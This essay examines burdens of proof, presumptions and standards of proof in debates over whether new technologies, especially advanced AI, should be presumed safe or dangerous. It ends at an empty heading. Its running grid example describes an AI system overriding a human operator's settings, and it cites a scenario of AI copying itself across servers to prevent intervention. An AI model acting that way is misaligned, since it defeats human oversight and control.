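# Burden of Proof and the Weighing of Evidence in Debates about Whether a Powerful New Technology Is Safe

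## What is a burden of proof, and what is the dispute about?

A burden of proof is an obligation on one party to a dispute to supply evidence or argument. If that party fails to meet it, the other side wins. The idea comes from law, where a court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. People now also apply it to new technologies that might do great harm, including drugs, industrial chemicals, particle colliders and, most prominently, advanced AI. Some people think such a technology should count as safe until someone shows it is dangerous, while others think it should count as dangerous until someone shows it is safe. Critics of both positions think such rules belong in debates and institutions and have no bearing on how likely the harm is.

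Suppose a company has built an AI system to run a national electricity grid and has tried it for three months in one small region. The region had no blackouts during the trial, but on two nights the system overrode a setting that a human operator had entered, and the company's engineers never found out why. The company now wants to extend the system to the whole country. Its managers conclude that the rollout should go ahead because nobody can show harm, while critics conclude that it should stop because nobody can show that the system is safe.

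The two sides can agree on every fact in the trial report. Three quiet months in one region are weak evidence about a national grid, and so are two unexplained overrides. Because the evidence is weak, each side wins under its own rule about who has the burden of proof.

### Burden, presumption and standard

A presumption is the position that stands until someone presents enough evidence against it. A standard of proof sets how strong that evidence must be. In the grid dispute, the company argues for a presumption of safety and the critics argue for a presumption of danger, but neither has said what standard of proof the other would have to meet.

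The legal scholar Barbara Underwood (1977), in *The Thumb on the Scales of Justice*, describes a burden by its location (which party loses if the burden is not met) and its weight (how persuasive the evidence must be). She prefers to picture a zone in which the facts are too close to call. The burden's weight sets the width of the zone, and the burden's location determines which party wins a case that falls inside it. She finds the picture of a party carrying a load misleading, partly because evidence from either side can satisfy the burden.

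Suppose a judge reads the trial report and puts the chance that the grid system is dangerous at 20%. If the standard is "more likely than not", the company wins no matter who bears the burden, because critics could not prove danger at 20% and the company could prove safety at 80%. If the standard is 90%, neither side can prove its case, so whoever bears the burden loses. More generally, for a standard *s* above one half, who bears the burden decides the outcome whenever the probability of danger is between 1 − *s* and *s*. Two people can therefore argue about who has the burden when they mostly disagree about the standard.

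Courts mostly use three standards of proof and seldom put numbers on them. The lowest is the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Lawrence Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, gives the example of a jury deciding whether a defendant's negligence caused an injury. If the jurors think the chance is 50% or less, the defendant wins. The next standard is clear and convincing evidence, and the highest is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is required for criminal convictions. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, note that lawyers still dispute what exactly a "preponderance" is.

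Courts use several standards of proof because mistakes differ in how bad they are and in who suffers them. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the US Supreme Court defended the ordinary civil standard by saying that it divides the risk of error roughly equally between the parties. American courts apply a higher standard when a statute or the Constitution requires one, and in some unusual cases of government coercion, such as when the government tries to take away someone's citizenship.

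The same case shows that the standard of proof (how strong the proof must be) can be disputed even when the location of the burden (who must provide the proof) is not. Sales representatives sued a food distributor for unpaid overtime, and the company replied that they were "outside salesmen", whom the overtime law exempts. The law put the burden of proving the exemption on the employer, and nobody asked the Court to move it. The trial judge ruled against the company because it had not proved the exemption by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard, was enough. It sent the case back without deciding whether the company had met that standard.

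In criminal trials the zone is very wide, since the prosecution loses unless its evidence is overwhelming. Many acquittals therefore come from the rule for close cases rather than from a belief that the defendant is innocent. This is why, as Underwood reports, lawyers often describe an acquittal as a refusal to find guilt. Similarly, a regulator can fail to find a product dangerous without finding it safe, or refuse to certify it as safe without finding it dangerous.

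Lawyers also distinguish the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for an issue to be worth deciding; a party who fails to do this can lose before a jury considers the matter. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides, up to the required standard, once the issue is open. The two burdens can fall on different parties, so that when one party meets the first, the other must meet the second. For the grid, a regulator might first ask the critics to point to something specific, such as the two overrides. Once they had done so, the company would have to persuade the regulator that the system is safe. This arrangement combines parts of both "show us the harm" and "show us that it is safe."

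### From the courtroom to public argument

A maxim of Roman law, *ei incumbit probatio qui dicit, non qui negat*, puts the burden of proof on the person who asserts something, not the person who denies it. Modern courts keep a version of this rule, with exceptions, such as the overtime case, that reflect fairness, convenience and policy. The State Bar of Michigan justifies the rule in civil suits on the grounds that a plaintiff disturbs the existing order by suing, and that a party who alleges a fact should bear the consequences of failing to prove it. The maxim helps little with the grid, because "it is safe" and "it is dangerous" are both assertions, and either side can reword its claim as a denial of the other's.

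Richard Whately, an Anglican theologian who later became Archbishop of Dublin, did the most to carry these ideas out of the courts. His *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) was a manual for people who had to argue in public, and he added the treatment of presumption in the third edition, of 1830. Whately defines a presumption in favour of a view as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the view stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it. This is different from "a preponderance of probability" in its favour. His example is the presumption of innocence, which means only that the accusers, rather than the prisoner, must make a case. It does not mean that most people who stand trial are innocent, or that the court takes the prisoner's innocence for granted, since he points out that it would then have to release him at once.

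Whately compares a speaker who has the presumption to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold the walls but lose if they march out to fight in the open. A man who answers an unsupported accusation by collecting proofs of his innocence makes this mistake. His proofs will probably fall short of certainty, and may raise suspicions that a simple denial would not have raised. This advice is tactical, and it explains why debaters argue so hard over who has the burden of proof.

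When the subject is a new technology, it is less clear which side has the presumption in its favour. Whately gives it to every existing institution, because "a change is not a good in itself" and whoever wants one should show cause. Critics of the company's proposal can cite this, since human operators run the grid now and the company wants the change. But a few pages later, Whately says that someone who wants to lift a restriction can answer that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", so its defenders must prove it necessary, and the company can use this argument. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, complain that Whately leaves the choice between rival presumptions to common sense. The complaint seems fair, because the two sides in such a dispute disagree about what common sense supports.

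In *Fallacies* (1884), the logician Alfred Sidgwick argued that rules about presumptions need an authority to lay them down, and that outside special institutions there is none. Godden and Walton quote his view that in ordinary argument the only penalty for misplacing the burden is that the assertion stays untested and the audience unconvinced. On this account, a demand for proof is a request for a favour, and a speaker who ignores it breaks no rule, although listeners may draw their own conclusions.

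In *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992), Richard Gaskins, an American scholar of law and philosophy, saw the argument "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong" becoming more common in public life. Logicians call this the argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as true because nobody has proved it false, or as false because nobody has proved it true. Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam* traces the first description of it to John Locke, in the seventeenth century. In *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, a chapter of an open textbook, Gibbons and Kingsbury (2024) give an example close to the grid case, in which a pesticide manufacturer defends its product by saying that its opponent has no evidence of harm. The same reasoning could be used to conclude that the pesticide must be harmful because nobody has proved it harmless.

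Gaskins was interested in how easily both sides of a dispute can argue from the same ignorance. Garver (1994), in a review of *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse*, uses the example of abortion. Both sides start from the premise that nobody knows for sure when life begins. One side concludes that we should give the benefit of the doubt to conception, and the other concludes that people should decide for themselves.

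Gaskins thought that arguments of this kind were driving people further apart. Klass and Faigenbaum (1994), in *The Enlightenment of Dialectics*, summarise his claim as saying that polarisation is increasingly irresolvable and that tribunals sharpen divisions they ought to settle. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the tactic is common. Garver describes Gaskins's book as drawing on argument theory, American legal disputes and nineteenth-century German philosophy, and such material can hardly establish that burden-shifting causes polarisation. Garver also doubts Gaskins's view that the tactic depends on concealment, since people may be able to negotiate over who must prove what once they state it openly. The evidence scholar Ronald Allen, as Walton and Macagno report, objected that a trial has to end in a decision despite uncertainty, and that an argument from ignorance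 is legitimate there because everyone knows the standards in advance. That defence does not easily apply to a public dispute about a power grid, where nobody has agreed to any standards.

### Three questions in one slogan

"Safe until shown dangerous" can be an answer to three different questions, and so can "dangerous until shown safe".

One question is what to believe. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An engineer who has read the trial report might have a credence of 0.2 that a national rollout would end in a serious failure. Whately's example of the prisoner shows that a presumption is different from a credence, since a court may presume a man innocent while everyone in the room has a credence of 0.9 that he did it. The engineer's credence should change in response to evidence, which can include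 a failure to find trouble if the search was good enough. The legal philosopher Giovanni Tuzet (2015) contrasts not knowing whether there are footprints in the snow with knowing that there are none.

Another question is who must give an argument to whom. The company wants other people to accept its system, and they may reasonably expect it to explain the two overrides before they do. But a person who must give an argument may still be right, as Copernicus was. Gibbons and Kingsbury say that he bore the burden of proof when he claimed that the earth goes round the sun, because almost everyone thought otherwise. On safety, they put the burden on whoever says that a product is safe, since too much care usually does less damage than too little. But they add that nobody can conclusively prove that a medicine introduced ten years ago has no long-term side effects, and that it would be unreasonable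 to demand such proof without a particular reason for suspicion.

Somebody still has to decide whether to switch the system on while the matter is unsettled, and leaving it off is also a decision. Either choice could be a mistake. A false alarm means treating a safe technology as dangerous. In this case, the country would needlessly keep its old control rooms, with their costs and outages. A missed danger means treating a dangerous technology as safe, which here could cause a national blackout.

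Institutions often need a rule for such choices even when no one can estimate the odds. Solum imagines a company that shreds its files under a routine policy a few days before a rival sues it. Nobody can say what the files would have shown, so nobody can claim that putting the burden on one side would make the verdict more accurate. The court must still put it on one side, and might choose the company to discourage other firms from shredding or because that seems fairer. According to Tuzet, when an argument from ignorance rests on a legal presumption, its conclusion is about what a court should treat as true, which may not be what is true.

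People shift between these questions without noticing. The grid company's managers may begin with a point about action (no one has found a reason to stop us) and end with a belief (the system is safe). Their critics can make the same shift in the other direction. Separating the questions does not settle the dispute, but it clarifies who disagrees with whom. Two engineers who share a credence of 0.2 in a serious failure may still vote differently on the rollout because one dreads a blackout more. Two others, with credences of 0.05 and 0.5, may agree that the company owes the grid's operators an account of those two nights.

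## Why presume a new technology safe until it is shown dangerous?

The managers of the grid company could defend their rule without appealing to ignorance. They could argue that people who want to stop others from doing something owe those others a reason, and that delay also harms people. These arguments concern what a government should do when it does not know how likely the harm is. The managers could also argue that the harm is unlikely, either because most earlier warnings of disaster proved wrong or because the disaster their critics fear is too outlandish to believe in without strong evidence.

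### The freedom to innovate

Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to extend human abilities, drafted a rule of this kind after a 2004 conference of his Extropy Institute. He was answering the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before harm is scientifically established. The first rule in More's *The Proactionary Principle* states that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity and that the "burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures."

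More's argument is less purely an appeal to liberty than it looks, because his "therefore" follows from the benefits of innovation in general. A particular technology might not have those benefits. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, relies more directly on liberty. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says that "permissionless innovation", his name for the idea that innovators should not need approval in advance, "is just about freedom". Writing for the blog Technology Liberation Front (2017), he says that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default", unless someone makes a "compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. He adds that society can deal with any other problems later.

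More and Thierer put the burden of proof on the same people but require them to show different things. Suppose the grid's critics can show a one-in-five chance of a national blackout. Thierer's wording requires a compelling case that the system *will* do serious harm, so the critics would probably lose. More would consider a restriction if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity", and this one plausibly has both. He would then discount the harm by how well people could adapt to it, and keep the restriction proportionate.

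Neither Thierer nor More rejects all regulation. *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, an article in Reason by a colleague of Thierer's, leaves room for testing, certification and some rules. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, published by the Mercatus Center, Thierer prefers education, social pressure, self-regulation and the enforcement of existing law, especially the common law. Like Thierer, More prefers the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compares the precautionary principle to an injunction that no court has issued.

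The best reply is that the freedom to take a risk does not obviously include the freedom to impose it on others. The company wants to connect its system to millions of homes whose occupants never agreed to the experiment, and they have a claim to be left alone too. Thierer could answer that almost everything people do endangers someone else, and that a society that gave everyone at risk a veto would have no cars. This is a good answer, but it means the size of the risk matters, and the presumption was supposed to let the company go ahead before anyone had established how large the risk was.

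Making companies pay for damage afterwards also has limits. If a company worth $10 billion causes a blackout that does $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for only 1% of the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much less reason to be careful than the public would want. If a technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The liberty argument is strongest where the worst outcome is small enough for someone to put right.

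Thierer also borrows from criminal law when he complains, in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), that precaution treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". But courts presume innocence largely because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong. A company waiting for approval loses money and time, and its customers lose the product's benefits. Those losses can be serious, but they are not like being sent to prison for something one did not do.

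### Benefits that never arrive

People also die because a cure came late or never came. Suppose a new medicine would save 5,000 lives a year, and a regulator wants two more years of trials. There is a 5% chance that the medicine has a hidden defect, which would kill 40,000 people before doctors noticed and which the trials would certainly find. Releasing the medicine now would lead to 2,000 deaths on average (5% of 40,000). Waiting would lead to 9,500 (95% of the 10,000 people a sound medicine would save in two years). The regulator should release it, even though it has not been shown to be safe.

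Deaths caused by delay are hard to see. If a regulator approves a medicine that kills people, newspapers can name the victims and officials may lose their jobs. If it delays a good medicine, patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them would have lived. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore wait too long. This known bias is a reason to adopt a presumption in favour of new technology, and not just to count deaths on both sides carefully, because the presumption would help counteract it.

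More applies the point widely, arguing that restrictions slow economic growth and so damage health, because richer countries tend to be healthier, and that limiting pesticides might raise cancer rates. He gives no estimate of either effect. He also says that if people had widely applied the precautionary principle in the past, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. This argument is more persuasive against a demand for complete proof of safety, which nobody can supply, than against a demand for reasonable testing.

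The Finnish philosopher Marko Ahteensuu (2007) makes this reply in general terms, arguing that the harmful side effects of precaution count only against implausible versions of the principle. More himself quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. A government that follows this wording has to consider what a restriction would cost. Ahteensuu concludes that the burden of proof stays with those who reject the principle, but More could just as easily assign it to those who accept it.

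By the same arithmetic, the regulator should wait if the defect would kill 400,000 people, because releasing the medicine would then kill 20,000 on average. The two options are equal when the defect would kill 190,000. Forgone benefits are a reason to count the losses on both sides, and most of More's rules call for this. The July 2005 version of *The Proactionary Principle* says to account for lost opportunities "as fully as direct effects". Someone who had done that would need More's rule about the burden of proof only when the totals were too close to decide the matter.

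The argument from bias still holds, but it depends on who decides. A presumption in favour of release may improve the decisions of a cautious regulator. But a company that earns money from every sale and pays for only part of the damage already has a reason to release too early, and the presumption adds to that bias.

### Failed predictions of disaster

Predictions that a new technology would bring catastrophe have usually been wrong. A 2007 post on the economics site Econlib defends "blanket skepticism about supposedly impending disasters". Thierer, quoted in Reason, says that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars. All were dangerous at first, and engineers made them safer by learning from failures.

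A record like this is evidence that people raise the alarm too easily, perhaps because frightening stories attract attention. If fifty people have warned of a catastrophe and all fifty were wrong, the fifty-first should expect some suspicion and should be able to say what is different this time.

But nobody can ever look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. If each of ten new technologies has a 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten. If each has a 50% chance, humanity has about one chance in a thousand. In either case, anyone alive at the end will look back on ten failed predictions of extinction, so they cannot tell from this record alone whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

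This reply is weaker than it appears, because the survivors know that they survived, and survival was about 900 times more likely in the safer world. An example from the philosopher John Leslie counts against the objection that survival tells them nothing because they could not have observed anything else. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and they all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about how far such reasoning extends to the survival of a species. The objection applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses, so failed predictions of epidemics, famines and crashes are ordinary evidence about predictions of that kind.

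A list of familiar technologies that people once feared will consist mostly of ones that turned out well, because societies stopped using many of the others. Asbestos and leaded petrol, for example, are less likely to be on it. Some warnings also look false because people acted on them. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so someone who counted only the disasters that happened might record the warning about them as a mistake.

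Thierer's example of aeroplanes is a good guide to AI if dangerous AI systems fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones. An early plane crash killed a few people and left wreckage for engineers to study, and AI developers can learn from small failures in the same way. Trial and error does not help, however, if the first serious failure is irreversible. People who disagree about the risks of AI often disagree about which of these to expect.

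### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Sceptics often add an example from Bertrand Russell's essay *Is There a God?* (1952). Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody could prove it was not there, but that would be no reason to believe in it. A sceptic can likewise say that being unable to prove an AI system will never escape human control and kill everyone is no reason to think that one will.

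Both points are sound. Evidence that would settle an everyday question can leave a very surprising claim improbable. For example, if a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises that probability to only about 1%.

People can apply the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence only after they agree on which claim is extraordinary. It would be extraordinary for AI to kill everyone, because no technology has ever done so. It would also be extraordinary for people to keep control of something that could outthink them in every field, because they have never done that. A sceptic who describes AI as another software product and a critic who describes it as a new kind of agent will each conclude that the other needs the extraordinary evidence, and the saying doesn't help them choose between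 the two descriptions.

Breaking the claim into steps may help. Suppose a catastrophe would happen only if companies built systems more capable than people, those systems pursued goals nobody intended, and the safeguards failed. If someone gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all three is 12.5%. These figures are only an illustration, and a sceptic may think any of the steps is much less likely. But the conclusion can sound outlandish even if none of the steps does, and people can investigate the particular steps they disagree about.

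The teapot is also a poor analogy for AI. People have good reason to think that there is no teapot, since they know how teapots are made and that nobody has launched one. Companies are openly trying to build AI systems more capable than people, and some of the builders are worried. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), VandeHei and Allen quote a memo in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two founders of OpenAI, warn that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The memo is not extraordinary evidence, and Altman and Brockman may have commercial reasons for writing it, but it is testimony from people who know the subject, and there is no such testimony for the teapot.

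People also take precautions against things they do not believe will happen. Someone who buys a smoke alarm does not expect the house to burn down. So evidence that is far too weak to justify believing in a danger may still justify a cheap safeguard against it.

### Who argues this way about AI?

Thierer is the clearest example, because he explicitly applies the presumption of safety to AI. Other well-known opponents of AI restrictions say less about who bears the burden of proof, and some say nothing about it.

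Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, comes close to presuming AI safe until it is shown dangerous in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He asks what testable hypothesis lies behind the fear that AI will kill everyone, and complains that people who hold this fear fall back on saying that nobody can prove it won't happen. This is Russell's point, and it puts the burden of proof on those who raise the alarm. He also compares the fear to earlier panics about new technologies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, he takes the argument from forgone benefits to an extreme, saying that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if people stopped that AI from existing. But to count those deaths, he would have to know what the AI would have done, including any harm.

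Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, mostly disputes the danger itself. In the Time interview *Yann LeCun*, he compares AI to the printing press, which also helped people spread misinformation, and says the benefits are so large that society might want to live with the risks. He sees no existential risk in current systems, though that leaves open what later ones might do. These are claims about the size of the benefits and dangers, and he could hold them while accepting that developers should have to prove their products safe.

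In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system pursuing harmful goals that its makers did not intend) a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. But they do not conclude that governments should treat AI as safe until someone proves otherwise. They want policies that would help whether or not their own view is right, such as better reporting of incidents and more research. In a 2024 essay arguing that AI risk probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, they came closer to assigning a burden of proof when they said that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that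 reasonable people can reject. This is the liberty argument, which concerns what a government must show before it uses force and leaves open how dangerous AI is.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has been the most influential of these critics in 2026. In July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat leading American systems on several tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he responded by opposing a requirement that the government approve models before release. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote, adding that the country could address risks "in a targeted way". His main reason was that other countries would not follow American rules. This is a version of the forgone-benefits argument in which the lost benefit is America's lead over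 China. It does not show that the models are safe, and having an American company build a dangerous model first would not make it safe.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told the companies that they were free to do so themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to their request for an approval process that would replace product liability. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026) relays a Bloomberg interview in which he said that these companies have a basic duty to make their own products safe and should not trade safety for legal exemptions.

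Sacks therefore gives developers a duty to make their products safe, but they would not have to prove this to anyone before release. If a product hurts someone, the injured person can sue and, under the ordinary rule, must prove the case. Constantin points out that Europe has also chosen liability, in a stricter form. From 9 December 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to show that the maker was careless. This makes compensation easier to win, but people can still claim it only after they have been harmed.

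On 30 November Amodei published a more detailed plan. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, Congress would require risk assessments and independent audits, place evaluators inside AI companies, and make the companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that big companies could absorb the fixed costs, but the many small custom models that businesses use could not. As VandeHei and Allen report it, his reply was about what the plan would cost and who would pay, and did not address who should have to prove what. Amodei could partly answer the objection by exempting small developers, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

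Sacks may have shifted slightly during the year, although his statements are not very consistent. In the September interview that 凤凰网 relays, he said he would accept some narrow rules and called independent audits a good idea if the auditors had no ties to the AI companies. Two days later, he said no new regulation was needed, as Rozen (2026) reports in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*.

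The larger change in 2026 came from the companies. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. In their November memo, Altman and Brockman went further, proposing that developers be required to prove their safeguards work before building systems above the next level of capability.

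## Why presume it dangerous until it is shown safe?

Altman and Brockman's proposal that developers should have to prove their safeguards work is close to a position environmentalists reached in the 1990s while arguing about chemicals and pollution. Supporters of that position usually call it the precautionary principle, but people use the name for rules with very different requirements.

### Rio and Wingspread

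In June 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed on the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, which More quoted, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

Under Principle 15, a government that ignores a suspected pollutant can no longer defend itself by pointing out that scientists still disagree. It can still justify doing nothing if the remedy costs too much or the likely damage is minor. The principle does not mention a burden of proof, and it does not require a company to show anything before selling a new chemical.

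In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They complained that existing methods gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them. In their statement, included in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they called for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

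Only that sentence reverses the burden of proof. Without it, the Wingspread rule would be a stricter version of Rio's, since it does not require that the damage be serious or irreversible, or that the measures be cost-effective.

In the power grid case, Rio's wording would let a regulator cite the two unexplained overrides and order another year of regional trials, if the extra safety was worth the delay. If the regulator did nothing, the company could go ahead without explaining anything. Under Wingspread's wording, the company would have to make its case first, and it would fail if it could not explain the overrides.

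It is less clear what the company would have to show, because the participants at Wingspread set no standard of proof. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, wrote that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness". Nobody could do that for any power grid, including the one that human operators run now. Carolyn Raffensperger, who took part in the meeting, asked for less in *The Precautionary Principle*, a fact sheet for the network. She wrote that proponents should show that a technology is "safe or necessary" and that there is no better alternative. A risky technology could therefore pass if people needed it enough. She gave drug approval as an existing example, and drug regulators do approve chemotherapy even though it is not harmless.

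Raffensperger also cites smoking. Doctors strongly suspected that it caused lung cancer long before they could prove it. Many smokers died in the meantime, while others quit because of the growing evidence. This is a good argument for acting on incomplete evidence, which Rio already allows. It does not show that the burden of proof should move, because the evidence against cigarettes was already substantial.

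### Risks of ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, would reverse the burden of proof for only some technologies. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish local harm from ruin, which is a loss that nobody can recover from. A gambler who loses some money can win it back, but one who loses everything cannot keep playing. Taleb and his colleagues think ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is right for local harm, but if people suspect that an activity could ruin a whole society or ecosystem, its proponents should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

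Part of their argument is that small risks add up when they are repeated. If an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time, the chance of ruin after *n* repetitions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 in 10,000, this is about 10% after 1,000 repetitions, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99% after 50,000. Each decision to take the risk may look reasonable, but a society that keeps making such decisions will eventually destroy itself.

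They also argue that people cannot learn about ruin by trial and error, because the evidence arrives too late to help. When the risk on each occasion is small, a record without accidents is weak evidence of safety, just as one player's survival does not show that Russian roulette is safe.

Finally, they treat ruin as an infinite loss. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every finite benefit. They conclude that weighing harms against benefits no longer makes sense.

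Repeating a risk makes eventual ruin certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If the first attempt carries a 1% risk and the risk halves with each later attempt, the total never reaches 2%. People who expect one dangerous transition to advanced AI, followed by much safer years, can accept the mathematics without thinking that ruin is inevitable.

The claim that ruin is an infinite loss has absurd implications. It would make a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin as unacceptable as a one-in-two chance. It would also forbid banning a technology if the ban slightly raised the risk of extinction from something else. Taleb and colleagues avoid such results by treating some risks as practically zero. For example, they say that scratching one's nose will not end life on Earth, because nature has survived trillions of small variations. That is sensible, but it relies on the kind of judgement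 about probability that the claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

Their choice of examples is also questionable. They would allow small amounts of nuclear power, because engineers have studied its dangers and an accident would stay local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and which reach almost everyone's food. But a gene can spread everywhere without doing harm, so putting these crops in the category of ruin requires a reason to think that harm would spread too.

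The AI systems that worry safety researchers would fit the category better. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) describe how a future system with harmful goals might copy itself across the world's servers to stop people from intervening, and they warn that humanity could lose control for good. Critics such as LeCun doubt that anything like this will happen, and the ruin argument gives them no reason to change their minds, because it is a guide to action for people who already take the danger seriously.

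### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that the strong form of the principle cannot guide anyone, and writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all". He argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that there are risks on all sides and that precautions create dangers of their own. A government that refuses to build nuclear power stations for fear of accidents may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people too. If it must avoid every activity that might do serious harm, it can neither build the stations nor refuse to.

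He explains that it is popular because people overlook some risks. Losses bother them more than missed gains, new dangers worry them more than familiar ones, and many assume that nature is benign. Someone who can vividly imagine an AI takeover may not think of the patients who will die because nobody used AI to find a cure.

Sunstein does not want governments to wait for proof of harm and accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation, so his objection does not apply to Rio's version. Wingspread's version can also avoid the contradiction, because it puts the burden on the proponent of an activity, and leaving things alone need not have a proponent. But its supporters must then explain why the harms of a new technology should count for more than the harms of doing without it.

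Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein ignores the difference between local harm and ruin. Someone who crosses the road risks their own life, but not everyone else's. A rule against ruin therefore does not forbid a delay that does serious but limited harm. This is a good answer for most technologies, because going without them does not threaten humanity's survival.

The argument for presuming danger is less complete for AI. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he also calls safe superintelligence a possible "meta-solution" to the other threats to human existence. If AI could prevent a nuclear war or a deadly pandemic, there is some chance of ruin whether people build it or not. A rule of avoiding ruin at all costs therefore can't settle whether to build it, and people have to compare the risks. That comparison may still favour waiting,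 because a ten-year delay adds only ten years of exposure to the other threats, whereas a loss of control could be permanent.

The philosopher Martin Peterson makes a more formal objection. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proves that no version of the principle can satisfy a short list of conditions that he thinks any reasonable decision rule should meet. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the premises of the more general of his two theorems:

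- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other, as long as the two outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **Dominance.** Do not prefer an act if the alternative turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- **Total order.** Preferences must rank all the available acts consistently.
- **Archimedes.** If the non-fatal outcomes get somewhat worse, some reduction in the likelihood of the fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

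The precautionary premise clashes with the last one. Suppose a farmer can switch to a pesticide that is less likely to improve the harvest but cuts the chance of 1,000 deaths from 3% to 2%, and suppose these two changes exactly balance. The two pesticides are then equally good. But the precautionary premise considers only the deaths, so if a drop of one percentage point is large enough to count, it makes the second pesticide better. (Peterson uses rough likelihoods, such as "very likely", instead of percentages.)

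Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but rejects some of the premises. People who believe in precaution often think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary gain can make up for a higher chance of them, so they have no reason to accept the Archimedes condition. He adds that Peterson assumes a decision-maker who can list every possible outcome. Many supporters of the principle care most about surprises, such as the damage that refrigerants did to the ozone layer. Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could answer each objection, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

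Boyer-Kassem is right that people who reject one of the theorem's premises need not accept its conclusion. But anyone who rejects this one by refusing all trades between deadly risks and other benefits would have to condemn ordinary speed limits. Countries let people drive fast enough to kill thousands every year because they value quick journeys. The refusal is easier to defend when the fatal outcome is human extinction. Peterson's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. It applies to rules for choosing an act, and he allows that the principle might work as a condition on how people make decisions. A requirement that companies submit evidence before they release a product is a condition of that kind.

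### The case for putting the burden on AI developers

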